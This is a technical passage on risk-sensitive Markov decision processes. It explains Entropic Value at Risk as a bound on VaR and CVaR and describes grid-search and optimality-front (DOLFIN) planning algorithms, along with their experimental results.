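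They therefore smooth the loss so that it curves everywhere and has a single minimum. Huber's loss, the usual smoothed version, does not guarantee a single minimum. For a return of −1 or 1 with equal probability, it can make every estimate from −0.5 to 0.5 equally good at level 0.5. But the single minimum of the new loss may not be the VaR. At level 0.2, the gamble at H has a lower quantile of 0 and an upper quantile of 40, and the new loss has its minimum at 20, no matter how slight the smoothing.

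The learned values converge with probability one to the solution of the smoothed recursion on a grid of levels, which can differ from the best VaR. This holds if the observed moves follow the true transition probabilities and if, for every combination of time, state, level and action, the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The proof covers runs with a fixed number of steps, with or without discounting.

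### The error from a grid of levels

For planning without smoothing, Hau and colleagues bound the error that the grid introduces. Rounding risk levels down gives a lower bound on the best VaR, and rounding them up gives an upper bound. The policy computed with the lower bound has a true VaR at least as high as that bound.

They give no formula for predicting the distance between the bounds, and no general formula is possible because VaR can jump between nearby levels. For example, with 4,096 evenly spaced levels, a level of 0.1 rounds down to 409/4096 ≈ 0.0999. On the tree, the best VaR is 10 at level 0.1 but 9 at the rounded level. If T paid 1,000, the best VaR would be 40 at level 0.1 and still 9 at the rounded level. The running-total method avoids such errors by rounding the rewards instead.

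The bounds were close together in experiments. Hau and colleagues planned for seven small problems with 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.9 and 4,096 levels, and simulated each policy 10,000 times. The table compares the returns at level 0.25. The distributional method stores whole return distributions but chooses every action by the VaR of its return at the original level.

| Problem | VaR with changing levels | Expected return | Nested VaR | Distributional method |
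|---|---|---|---|---|
| cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.72 | −86.10 | −9.20 |
| inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.60 | 202.49 | 234.75 |
| inventory 2 | 968.31 | 957.45 | 953.00 | 953.00 |
| machine replacement | −2.84 | −2.95 | −20.00 | −18.21 |
| population control | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 |
| river swim | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Changing the risk level gave the best result or tied for it in every problem. In four problems, the lower and upper bounds agreed to the precision reported. For the second inventory problem they were 967.60 and 970.08, so a better policy could improve the result by at most about 0.3%. The advantage over maximising expected return was about 1% in the inventory problems but much larger in gambler's ruin. Using the original level at every step, as the last two methods do, was often worse than ignoring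 risk.

These policies came from planning with known probabilities. A separate test ran VaR-Q-learning with 256 levels, sampling one move for every state and action in each round. After 20,000 rounds, the learned values were close to the planned ones, and the policies performed similarly. Hau and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to infinite runs and continuous states, and whether it provably converges without smoothing.

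### Losses beyond the target

An exact method for VaR does not limit losses that VaR doesn't measure. In a state with level 1, every action is optimal, so the agent may lose any amount there. It could choose the action with the highest expected return in such states without lowering its VaR. In other states, however, it could still risk a huge loss whenever the probability of that loss is within the level.

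VaR is a reasonable goal when it hardly matters how far an outcome falls short of the target. Li and colleagues give the example of a cloud computing company that wants to satisfy 99% of its customers. When a shortfall could be ruinous, a policy with a nearly optimal CVaR may be better than one with the best possible VaR.

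## Bounding VaR and CVaR through exponential moments: Entropic Value at Risk

The exact methods for VaR and CVaR all need an extra number in the state. The entropic risk measure (ERM) doesn't, but it requires the user to choose a parameter β that few people could specify. Entropic Value at Risk (EVaR) instead takes a level α, as VaR and CVaR do, and uses ERM to compute a lower bound on both. Ahmadi-Javid (2012) introduced it in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* as the tightest such bound obtainable from the Chernoff inequality, a standard tool for bounding the probability of rare events.

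### From a threshold probability to EVaR

Take a target z and any β above zero. The quantity exp(β(z − X)) is at least 1 whenever the return X is at or below z, and it is positive otherwise. Its mean is therefore at least the probability of ending at or below z:

P[X ≤ z] ≤ exp(βz) · E[exp(−βX)].

This is the Chernoff bound. It holds for every β, so we can pick the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. For the gamble plan and a target of 5, the best β is about 0.165 and the bound is 0.45, while the true probability is 0.1.

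To get a bound on VaR, fix the right-hand side at α and solve for z. Taking logarithms gives

z = ERM_β(X) + log(α)/β.

The return is at or below this z with probability at most α, so VaR at level α is at least z. EVaR is the best bound of this kind:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of ( ERM_β(X) + log(α)/β ).

The second term is negative and works like a fee. With a small β, ERM is close to the mean but the fee is large. With a large β, the fee is small but ERM is close to the worst case. On the tree at level 0.5, the expression in brackets takes these values:

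| β | Safe plan | Gamble plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −4.37 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 2.56 | 5.40 |
| 0.14 | 4.53 | 5.71 |
| 0.2 | 6.01 | 5.46 |
| 1 | 8.69 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 8.999 | 0.32 |

The gamble plan has an EVaR of 5.71, at β ≈ 0.14. For the safe plan the expression equals 9 − log(1 + exp(−β))/β, which rises towards 9 as β increases but never reaches it, so the plan's EVaR is 9. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, prove that some β attains the supremum exactly when the worst outcome has a probability below α. The safe plan's worst outcome has probability 0.5, which equals α. In such cases EVaR is the worst outcome.

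### Why EVaR is never above CVaR

For rewards,

EVaR_α(X) ≤ CVaR_α(X) ≤ VaR_α(X).

The second inequality holds because CVaR is an average of quantiles at levels up to α. The first follows from the threshold form of CVaR and the fact that 1 + u is never above exp(u). Fix β and let b be the bound it gives, so that E[exp(β(b − X))] = α. Now use b + 1/β as the threshold. The expected shortfall below it is

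(1/β) · E[(1 + β(b − X))⁺] ≤ (1/β) · E[exp(β(b − X))] = α/β.

CVaR is at least the threshold minus the quotient of this shortfall and α, and this lower bound equals (b + 1/β) − 1/β = b. This holds for every β, so CVaR is at least EVaR.

So EVaR bounds CVaR more closely than it bounds VaR, although its derivation started from VaR. It is the tightest bound on CVaR only among bounds built from exponential moments. The 2025 paper *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* calls it the tightest coherent bound on CVaR, which cannot be literally true because CVaR is itself coherent.

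### The worst mean within an entropy limit

EVaR also has a reweighting form. An earlier section wrote ERM as a worst-case mean in which an opponent may change the probabilities at a price. Write D(ξ) for the relative entropy of the new probabilities ξ with respect to the true ones. Substituting that form gives

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β of min over ξ of { Σ ξ(ω)·X(ω) + (1/β)·[ D(ξ) − log(1/α) ] }.

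If D(ξ) is at most log(1/α), the square bracket is zero or negative, so no β can lift the value above the mean under ξ. EVaR is therefore no higher than the lowest mean within that limit. Ahmadi-Javid's *Addendum* (2012) uses convex duality to prove that the two are equal:

EVaR_α(X) = min { Σ ξ(ω)·X(ω) : D(ξ) ≤ log(1/α) }.

ERM fixes the price of changing the probabilities, whereas EVaR fixes how much change is allowed and lets the price adjust.

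This form gives a second proof that EVaR is at most CVaR, which Föllmer and Knispel state in one line in *Convex Risk Measures*. CVaR's opponent can multiply each probability by at most 1/α. The logarithm of each factor is then at most log(1/α), and so is the average of these logarithms, the relative entropy. EVaR's opponent can therefore make every change that CVaR's opponent can. It can also make others, because a limit on the average allows it to multiply some probabilities by much more than 1/α.

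The gamble plan at level 0.5 shows the difference:

| Return | True probability | CVaR's worst case | EVaR's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 21 | 8 | 5.7 |

CVaR's opponent can raise the probability of a return of 0 only to 0.2. Its change to the distribution has a relative entropy of 0.51, which is below EVaR's limit of log 2 ≈ 0.69. EVaR's opponent uses the full limit to raise the probability of a return of 0 to more than four times its true value. Its best choice always multiplies the true probabilities by exp(−βX) and rescales them to sum to 1, so good outcomes become rare but keep some probability.

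EVaR therefore depends on the whole distribution, whereas CVaR depends only on the tail. Raising the gamble's prize from 40 to four million lifts the plan's EVaR from 5.71 to 5.77 and leaves its CVaR at 8. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler note that, under mild conditions, the gap between the two measures vanishes if all the outcomes outside the tail become extremely good. The opponent then has to move all the probability into the tail, which uses up the limit of log(1/α) and leaves nothing for rearranging probability within the tail.

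EVaR's reweighting form protects against errors in the model only for outcomes that the model includes. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a reweighting with finite relative entropy cannot give weight to an outcome whose true probability is zero. If the modeller forgot that the gamble can also lose 1000, the plan's EVaR at level 0.5 would stay at 5.71, however large the forgotten loss. VaR and CVaR also ignore outcomes missing from the model.

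### Scale, pooling and time

Unlike ERM, EVaR ranks plans the same way whether returns are measured in dollars or cents. Multiplying the return by c > 0 also multiplies ERM's effective β by c, but EVaR searches over all β > 0, which cancels this effect, so EVaR_α(cX) = c · EVaR_α(X).

EVaR is coherent, like every worst-case mean over a fixed set of reweightings, so it also favors pooling. In the earlier example of two bonds that never default together, EVaR at level 0.05 is −97 for a single bond and −50 for a portfolio split equally between the two. An investor who uses EVaR would therefore diversify, unlike one who uses VaR.

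By the Kupper–Schachermayer theorem, the mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures of the final distribution that can be time consistent, so EVaR is not time consistent. On the tree at level 0.5, the safe plan has an EVaR of 9 at the start, against 5.71 for the plan to gamble. Once the coin has come up heads, the gamble has an EVaR of 10.1, and an agent that recalculates would switch to it, just as under CVaR. But for a fixed β, EVaR's formula contains only ERM and a constant, so an agent that keeps the β it chose at the start has no reason to switch. The planning algorithms in the next section rely on this.

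### How tight the bound is

For a normally distributed return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, ERM is μ − βσ²/2. The best β is √(2·log(1/α))/σ, which gives

EVaR_α(X) = μ − σ·√(2·log(1/α)).

The three measures then lie this many standard deviations below the mean:

| Level α | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 2.063 | 2.448 |
| 0.001 | 3.090 | 3.367 | 3.717 |
| 0.000001 | 4.753 | 4.948 | 5.257 |

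For normally distributed returns, EVaR deducts 19% more from the mean than CVaR does at level 5%, but only 6% more at one in a million. EVaR at 5% deducts about as much as CVaR at 1.9% or VaR at 0.7%. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* gives explicit formulas for several other distributions, including the Poisson, gamma and Laplace. For returns without such a formula, computing the EVaR of a given plan requires a search over one parameter, β. The expression being maximized is concave in 1/β, so any local maximum is also the global one.

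EVaR works well for returns built from many small independent rewards, because such returns are close to normal. An agent that collects 10 for each head in a hundred coin flips has a VaR of 420 at level 0.05, a CVaR of 397 and an EVaR of 378, while nested CVaR gives 0. Föllmer and Knispel show that for n independent rewards, each with standard deviation σ, EVaR's deduction per reward shrinks like σ·√(2·log(1/α)/n). This is 1.22 per flip for a hundred flips and 0.12 for ten thousand. ERM with a fixed β of 0.1 deducts 1.20 per flip regardless of the number of flips. EVaR's deduction per flip shrinks because its best β falls as the total becomes more variable.

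Once the return is close to normally distributed, the ratio between the deductions of EVaR and CVaR depends only on the level, so more flips do not improve it. But both deductions become small compared with the total, so the gap between the two measures falls from about 5% of CVaR for a hundred flips to 0.4% for ten thousand.

A rare, large loss is a bad case. Suppose a plan loses 1000 with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. For such two-outcome returns, Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, reduces the worst case to a single equation. If p is below α, the opponent raises the probability of the loss to the q above p that satisfies

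q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = log(1/α).

At level 0.05 this gives:

| True probability of the loss | Under CVaR | Under EVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.26 |

VaR is 0 in all three cases. With p = 0.001, CVaR is −20 and EVaR is −534, so an agent that maximises EVaR would pay 500 for insurance against an expected loss of 1. The ratio of EVaR to CVaR has no upper bound, because CVaR's opponent can raise the probability only to a fixed multiple of p, while the q available to EVaR's opponent falls roughly like 1/log(1/p).

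The problem is worse when losses have heavy tails. If a loss is log-normal, E[exp(−βX)] is infinite for every β, so EVaR is minus infinity even though CVaR is finite. Returns in a finite MDP with a fixed number of steps are bounded, so this cannot happen there.

When the return has only a few possible values, the quality of the bound depends on where the level falls. The bound equals CVaR for the safe plan at level 0.5, because the worst outcome fills the tail, but it is 2.3 too low for the gamble plan. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, observe that the bounds tend to be tighter when rewards are rich and tails are light. Rich rewards also produce many different running totals, so the EVaR bound is often tightest where the exact method needs the most computation. Hau and colleagues, who applied EVaR to discounted MDPs in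 2023, knew of no systematic analysis of the error, so one has to measure it for each problem.

### What the bound guarantees

If a plan has an EVaR of 9, its CVaR and VaR are at least 9, so a plan that meets a minimum requirement on EVaR also meets it on the other two. EVaR suits a cautious user because it never overstates CVaR or VaR, whereas the risk-level recursion for CVaR can give a value that is too high. Together, the two methods bound the best CVaR without computing it. On the tree at level 0.5, maximising EVaR gives 9 and the recursion gives 9.74, so the best CVaR lies between these numbers.

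The guarantee concerns the value of the chosen plan, not its rank among all plans:

| Level | Plan | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | safe | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.15 | gamble | 10 | 3.33 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | safe | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | gamble | 10 | 8 | 5.71 |
| 0.65 | safe | 10 | 9.23 | 9.07 |
| 0.65 | gamble | 40 | 10.77 | 8.08 |

At level 0.5, maximising EVaR selects the plan with the best CVaR. At 0.15 it selects the safe plan, which has the best CVaR but a VaR 1 below the best available. At 0.65 it still selects the safe plan, although this is worse by 1.54 in CVaR and by 30 in VaR. Maximising EVaR selects the safe plan at every level below about 0.705, whereas maximising CVaR switches to the gamble at 0.617.

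Choosing the plan with the highest EVaR loses at most the gap between CVaR and EVaR on the plan with the best CVaR. This holds because the chosen plan's CVaR is at least its EVaR, which is at least the EVaR of the plan with the best CVaR. At level 0.65 the gap is 10.77 − 8.08 = 2.69, and the actual loss in CVaR is 1.54. A loose bound on a bad plan does no harm, since the agent would reject that plan anyway. But the agent can choose a worse plan when the bound is loose on the best plan and tight on a mediocre one, as with the insurance against a rare loss. The same argument applies to VaR, where the gap is often larger.

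### Other convex bounds on a quantile

EVaR belongs to a family that Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, studied for problems with a limit on the probability of a bad event. In place of the exponential, take any convex function ψ that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and is above 1 for positive arguments. Then for any scale t > 0,

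P[X ≤ z] ≤ E[ψ((z − X)/t)].

Solving for the level α, as before, gives a lower bound on VaR, and a smaller ψ gives a tighter bound. ψ is nonnegative and, because it is convex, never falls below its tangent at zero. After rescaling, every useful choice of ψ is therefore at least (1 + u)⁺, which is zero up to u = −1 and then rises linearly. This function produces CVaR, so CVaR is the tightest bound on VaR in this family, and the exponential gives a looser one.

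The exponential bound is easier to compute because the exponential of a sum of independent terms is a product, so its mean is the product of the separate means. The mean of (1 + u)⁺ doesn't factor this way and can be hard to compute even when the separate distributions are simple. Ahmadi-Javid makes the same argument for EVaR, showing that a broad class of problems is tractable with EVaR but not with CVaR. In an MDP, the product form makes it possible to optimize ERM without tracking the running total.

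Other measures limit the opponent differently. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) replaces relative entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order p. For p above 1, its measures need only a finite p-th moment instead of exponential moments, so they can handle some heavy-tailed distributions that EVaR cannot. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) adds Total-Value-at-Risk, which is never above EVaR and so is a looser bound on VaR and CVaR.

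Nemirovski and Shapiro also tested how conservative the exponential bound is in a one-period portfolio problem with cash and 64 risky assets. The aim was to find the highest profit target that a portfolio would miss with probability at most 0.05. The exponential bound gave a portfolio with a target of 5.9%, which it missed in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, far less often than the limit allowed. A separate calculation showed, with 99.9% reliability, that no portfolio could meet the limit with a target above 8.0%.

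They recovered part of the difference by setting the bound at a less cautious level than their target and checking the result by simulation. Raising the level from 0.05 to 0.3 increased the promised profit to 6.9%, and the portfolio fell short of it 4.3% of the time. For a normally distributed return, EVaR at a level of about 0.26 equals VaR at 0.05.

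## Planning with entropic bounds: algorithms, guarantees and measured losses

Finding the policy with the best EVaR means maximising over policies and over β. The order of two maximisations does not matter, so one can fix β first:

max over π of EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of h(β), with h(β) = ( max over π of ERM_β(X) ) + log(α)/β.

For a given β, the term log(α)/β is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the best ERM, which can be computed with an ordinary recursion. Hau and colleagues conclude in their 2023 paper that if some β attains the supremum, the best EVaR policy is also the best ERM policy for that β. This policy is therefore deterministic and Markov.

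Planning with EVaR is easier than its reweighting form suggests. Grand-Clément writes the EVaR of a policy, like its CVaR, as a robust decision problem in which a single limit on the adversary covers all periods and states together. Fixing β replaces this limit with a separate penalty on the adversary at each step, which leaves only the search over β.

### The search can have several peaks

On the tree at level 0.5, h takes these values:

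| β | Plan with the best ERM | h(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | gamble | 5.40 |
| 0.14 | gamble | 5.71 |
| 0.1785 | either | 5.59 |
| 0.2 | safe | 6.01 |
| 1 | safe | 8.69 |
| 5 | safe | 8.999 |

A search that starts at a small β and only moves uphill would stop at β = 0.14 and return the gamble plan, whose EVaR is 5.71, although the safe plan's EVaR is 9. For a single plan, the expression is concave in 1/β and has one peak, but the maximum over several plans can have more than one. Hau and colleagues prove this with their own two-action example. The extra peaks rule out the standard fast methods for maximising a function of one variable.

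No β attains the supremum in this example, so the right choice is the policy that is best for every sufficiently large β. Hau and colleagues leave a full treatment of this case to later work.

### A grid with a guarantee

Since climbing is unsafe, Hau and colleagues evaluate h on a grid. Let Δ be the largest possible range of the return and δ the error one is willing to accept. The grid starts at

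β₁ = 8δ/Δ²

and continues by the rule

1/β_{k+1} = 1/β_k − δ/log(1/α)

until β reaches log(1/α)/δ. The points are thus evenly spaced in 1/β, close together where β is small and far apart where it is large.

The error bound uses the fact that ERM and the penalty both fall as β rises. From one grid point to the next, ERM cannot increase and the penalty shrinks by exactly δ, so no β between them can beat the lower grid point by more than δ. Beyond the last grid point, the remaining penalty is at most δ, so the possible gain is also at most δ. Below the first grid point, β₁, the penalty is larger than at β₁, and ERM can exceed its value at β₁ by no more than the gap between that value and the mean. This gap is at most β₁Δ²/8, which equals δ.

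The grid has about Δ² · log(1/α)/(8δ²) points. On the tree, where returns span a range of 40, keeping the error to 1 at level 0.5 requires about 139 points, and keeping it to 0.1 requires nearly 14,000.

For an infinite discounted run, each ERM problem also needs the truncation described earlier. With S states, A actions and a fixed discount factor, the running time grows at most like S²A · (log(1/δ)/δ)². The theorem states an error of δ, but its proof adds another δ for the truncation, so one should run the algorithm with half the intended tolerance. Hau and colleagues believe this was the first polynomial-time approximation for a coherent, law-invariant measure in discounted MDPs that returns a policy without memory. The mean and the worst case are also coherent, so the claim applies only to measures between them.

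The guarantee covers EVaR only. A finer grid does not reduce the loss in CVaR that comes from the bound itself.

### Results on five problems

Hau and colleagues tested the search at level 0.1 on five small problems and estimated each policy's results from 100,000 simulated runs. The risk-level recursion in the last column can overvalue plans, and it also had only a limited grid.

| CVaR at level 0.1 | EVaR search | Expected return | Nested CVaR | ERM, β = 0.5 | Risk-level recursion |
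|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| machine replacement | −4.62 | −4.56 | −10.00 | −4.58 | −4.83 |
| gambler's ruin | 7.87 | 5.47 | 0.00 | 7.64 | 8.27 |
| inventory 1 | 76.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| inventory 2 | 195 | 193 | 135 | 182 | 82 |
| river swim | 382 | 379 | 217 | 217 | 101 |

The EVaR search finds the policy with the best CVaR in three of the problems. Its CVaR is 46% better than that of the risk-neutral policy, which maximises expected return, in the first inventory problem, and about 1% better in the second inventory problem and the river. In machine replacement, the risk-neutral policy does slightly better, even on EVaR, where it scores −6.53 against −6.73. This gap of 0.20 is within the search's tolerance of 2 for that problem, so it does not contradict the theorem.

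Gambler's ruin is the least favourable case for the EVaR policy. The gambler starts with 7, wins each bet with probability 0.7 and earns a reward of 1 per period after reaching 10. The risk-level recursion gives a policy with a CVaR of 8.27, compared with 7.87 for the EVaR policy. The gap is larger for VaR, where the risk-neutral policy gets 12.6 and the EVaR policy 10.8. The EVaR policy also has a lower expected return, 14.3 compared with 17.1. It is probably more cautious because a gambler who goes broke earns nothing, and EVaR gives that outcome more weight than CVaR or VaR does.

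Two simplified versions of the algorithm show which parts matter. Keeping β the same at every step, instead of shrinking it with the discount factor, lowers the CVaR in the river problem from 382 to 217. Replacing the grid of β values with the same number of evenly spaced values up to 10 lowers the CVaR in the first inventory problem from 76.6 to 47.8.

The search typically solved 20 to 50 ERM problems and took 1 to 6 seconds, while the risk-level recursion took 15 to 780 seconds. In the river problem, Hau and colleagues set the range of returns to 10, although the chosen policy's mean return is 491 above the average of its worst tenth of returns. Unless they rescaled the rewards first, the error bound does not apply to that run. The comparison also omits the exact running-total method, so it ranks the policies but does not show how close any of them comes to the best CVaR.

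### Total reward without discounting

With discounting, β shrinks at each step, so the best policy depends on time. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, 2025) proves that a stationary policy is optimal for both ERM and EVaR when the agent maximises total reward without discounting. The proof assumes that the MDP is transient, meaning that every run eventually ends under any stationary policy, and it allows both positive and negative rewards.

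The algorithms work with the average exponential directly. Let W(s) be the smallest achievable value of E[exp(−β · remaining reward)] from state s, with W = 1 once the run has ended. Then

W(s) = min over a of Σ p(s' | s, a) · exp(−β · r(s, a, s')) · W(s').

Time does not appear in this equation, because β stays the same at every step. The agent therefore faces the same choice each time it returns to a state.

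For a fixed policy, the equation is linear in W. This leads to the three solution methods that Su and colleagues propose. Exponential value iteration applies the equation repeatedly. Policy iteration solves the linear equations for the current policy, switches to better actions where there are any, and repeats. The linear program looks for the largest W that satisfies

W(s) ≤ Σ p(s' | s, a) · exp(−β · r(s, a, s')) · W(s')

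for every state and action. When the minimum is finite, the largest such W is the correct one, since no table that satisfies all the inequalities can exceed the average exponential of any policy for which that average is finite.

Transience alone does not keep W finite. Take the broken machine from the discussion of nested measures, which costs 1 per day and whose repair succeeds each day with probability 0.5. Here W = exp(β) · (0.5 + 0.5 · W), which gives

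W = exp(β)/(2 − exp(β)) for β below log 2 ≈ 0.693.

For a larger β, W is infinite and ERM is minus infinity, even though the machine is certain to be repaired eventually. Each extra day of delay halves the probability but more than doubles the exponential weight.

EVaR avoids the problem because it can be computed with a smaller β. At level 0.5, the best β is about 0.435, which gives an EVaR of −4.40. At the same level, CVaR is −3 and nested CVaR is minus infinity.

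A small version of gambler's ruin shows what a stationary policy looks like. A gambler with 2 chips can leave with them or bet one chip at a time, winning each bet with probability 0.7, and has to stop on reaching 0 or 4. With k chips, a single bet improves ERM when

0.7 · exp(−β) + 0.3 · exp(β) < 1.

Because k cancels, the gambler plays on at every capital if β is below log(7/3) ≈ 0.847 and otherwise leaves at once. A gambler who plays on reaches 4 chips with probability 0.845. Under EVaR, playing on is better than leaving only at levels above 0.724, but under CVaR it is better from 0.31 upwards. At level 0.5, an agent that maximises EVaR therefore leaves with 2 chips, although playing on has a CVaR of 2.76.

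Su and colleagues suggest that total reward may suit many risk-averse problems better than discounted reward. For the expected return, the choice is often a matter of convenience, because a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same result as a 10% chance that the run ends after each step. The two are not equivalent under a risk measure such as ERM. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1. The discounted return is exactly 10, so its ERM is 10 at every β. If the run instead ends at random, the mean is still 10, but the ERM at β = 0.1 is 7.19 because the run may end early. Discounting leaves out this risk when it is used to represent a process that might stop.

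### A finite list of optimal policies

Much of the work a grid does is redundant, since on the tree it solves 139 ERM problems to choose between two plans. In their 2025 paper on planning with entropic risk measures, Marthe and colleagues instead look for the values of β at which the best policy changes. They call these values breakpoints, and the list of policies between them is the optimality front.

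The front is finite when the number of steps is fixed. Each policy's average exponential is a finite sum of exponentials, such as 0.2 + 0.8 · exp(−40β). Two different sums can be equal at only finitely many values of β, and there are finitely many deterministic Markov policies, so the best policy changes only finitely many times as β varies. The same policy can be optimal on several separate intervals of β.

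Counting pairs of policies gives a bound on the number of breakpoints that is exponential in the number of states and steps, but Marthe and colleagues observed far fewer. In single decisions with randomly generated reward distributions, the average rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions went from 5 to 50. They also prove that when rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random from continuous distributions, each breakpoint almost surely changes the action in only one state at one time. Neighbouring policies on the front are then nearly identical, so it is easy to see how a little more caution changes the policy.

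### How far β can move before the policy changes

To find breakpoints without testing every β, one needs to know how far it is safe to jump. Consider a single decision. Let U be the ERM of the best action minus that of the second best, and let Δ be the range of possible returns. Marthe and colleagues prove that the best action stays the same for every β′ with

|β′ − β| ≤ β · U/Δ.

This is because raising β by ε multiplies each term exp(−βx) by exp(−εx), so the product of β and ERM rises by at least ε times the lowest return and at most ε times the highest. The best action's lead over any other, measured in this product, starts at β · U or more and therefore shrinks by at most ε · Δ.

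At β = 0 the formula gives an interval of length zero, so a separate bound covers that case. The best action stays the same from β = 0 up to β = 8U/Δ², where U is now the difference between the two means.

At H, the gamble's mean is 23 higher than the safe reward and the returns span 40, so the first jump goes from 0 to 8 · 23/1600 = 0.115. There the gamble's ERM is 13.65, a lead of 4.65, which allows a jump to 0.128. The next two jumps reach 0.139 and 0.148. The jumps keep shrinking because the gamble's lead falls to zero at the breakpoint. Once they are smaller than a chosen minimum, the algorithm moves by that minimum until the best action changes. With a minimum of 0.001, it passes the breakpoint at 0.1785 after 18 evaluations, whereas an even grid with the same spacing would need about 180.

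The same reasoning works for a whole MDP, but the jump then depends on the smallest lead in any state at any time, so a single near-tie would slow the entire search. Marthe and colleagues avoid this by searching for breakpoints separately in each state.

### The DOLFIN algorithm

The full algorithm, DOLFIN (Distributional Optimality Front Iteration), combines this search with backward recursion:

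1. Choose the largest β to consider. After the last step, there is one interval, from 0 to that β, and the remaining return is 0.
2. Go back one step. For each state and each interval found so far, the later actions are already fixed. Compute the full distribution of the remaining return for every action.
3. Search the interval for breakpoints with the jumps described above, and split it wherever the best action changes.
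4. For each new interval, store the best action and its return distribution, and pass both back to the previous step.
5. At the start, the result is a list of policies, each with its interval of β and its return distribution. Compute the measure of interest for each distribution and choose the best policy.

Breakpoints from later steps remain breakpoints at earlier ones, so the algorithm never has to merge or search an interval again. The number of searches is at most proportional to the product of the numbers of states, steps and breakpoints.

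Storing return distributions makes the repeated ERM calculations quick, but it brings back part of the computational burden of the running-total method. If there are a million possible totals, a distribution can have a million entries. But the policies still do not depend on the total, and the distributions can be approximate. One could also skip storing the distributions and estimate each policy's CVaR by simulation at the end.

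The minimum step leaves a small risk that the search will skip a policy that is optimal only on an interval narrower than that step. Marthe and colleagues know of no simple test for whether another optimal policy lies between two known ones.

### Choosing by the true measure

The last step of DOLFIN evaluates CVaR, VaR or the threshold probability itself instead of the entropic bound. On the tree, the front consists of the gamble plan for β up to 0.1785 and the safe plan above. Direct evaluation gives:

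| Measure | Gamble plan | Safe plan | Choice from the front | Choice by EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 8 | 9 | safe | safe |
| VaR at level 0.15 | 10 | 9 | gamble | safe |
| CVaR at level 0.65 | 10.77 | 9.23 | gamble | safe |

The front gives the right plan in every row, while maximising EVaR gives the wrong one in two of them.

The tree is an easy test because the front contains all of its deterministic plans. The three-action example on which the risk-level recursion failed is more informative. Its front contains the large gamble for β up to about 0.0012, the moderate gamble from there to about 0.0066, and the certain 0 above that. These are the best actions for CVaR at levels 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so one computation finds the best plan for all three levels, which no policy that tracks the risk level can do.

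The front generally includes the policy with the best expected return and the one with the best EVaR. Apart from numerical error, the chosen policy is therefore never worse than either of them on the user's measure, so EVaR's guarantee on the loss in CVaR also applies to that policy.

The front cannot contain a policy that needs memory. In the example with state M, the best policy on the front has a CVaR of 9 at level 0.2, compared with 9.5 for the plan that depends on past earnings.

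### The inventory experiment

Marthe and colleagues measure this loss on an inventory problem. A store can hold up to 10 units and runs for 10 periods. Demand in each period is binomial with a mean of 5. Each unit sells for 4, holding a unit costs 1, and an order costs 3 plus 2 per unit. A single run of DOLFIN found a front of 20 policies. Under each policy, if the stock in a period is at or below some number, the store orders enough to bring it up to another number.

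The table gives the probability, in cases per million runs, that total profit is at or below a target. The targets are fractions of the best achievable mean. The running-total method gives the exact optimum.

| Method | 1/4 of the mean | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimality front | 12.6 | 84.0 | 3,260 | 87,800 |
| entropic bound | 23.3 | 118 | 3,280 | 87,800 |
| expected return | 111 | 424 | 5,730 | 97,700 |
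| nested threshold probability | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| exact optimum | 0.629 | 8.22 | 785 | 44,700 |

When the target is a quarter of the mean, the best policy on the front misses it with probability 1.26 × 10⁻⁵. The risk-neutral policy misses it about nine times as often, and the policy with the best entropic bound about twice as often. The nested objective's policy does worse than the risk-neutral one and always misses the higher targets.

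The exact optimum is still 20 times lower than the front's result. Marthe and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. The store's earnings vary widely in every period, so for the same stock at the same time, its profit so far can be far above or far below the target, and the best order differs between the two cases. A policy from the front has to place the same order in both. However, the experiment does not include the best Markov policy for each target, so Markov policies that are not on the front might close part of the gap.

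When the target is a quarter of the mean, switching from the risk-neutral policy to the front prevents 98 of the 110 avoidable failures per million, or 89%. At three quarters, it prevents 9,900 of 53,000, or 19%. The front therefore achieves most of the possible improvement for very rare failures, and remembering past rewards further reduces an already tiny probability. For ordinary bad results, most of the possible improvement requires remembering past rewards. The ratios alone are misleading because they fall from 20 at a quarter of the mean to 2 at three quarters, which makes forgetting past rewards look less important for moderate targets.

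### When forgetting costs nothing

In the Cliff problem, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, and each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. Falling gives a reward of −0.5, and reaching the goal within 15 steps gives between 0.5 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. The front's best policy fails to reach the goal with probability 0.0465, which equals the exact optimum to the precision reported. The risk-neutral policy's failure probability is 0.0484.

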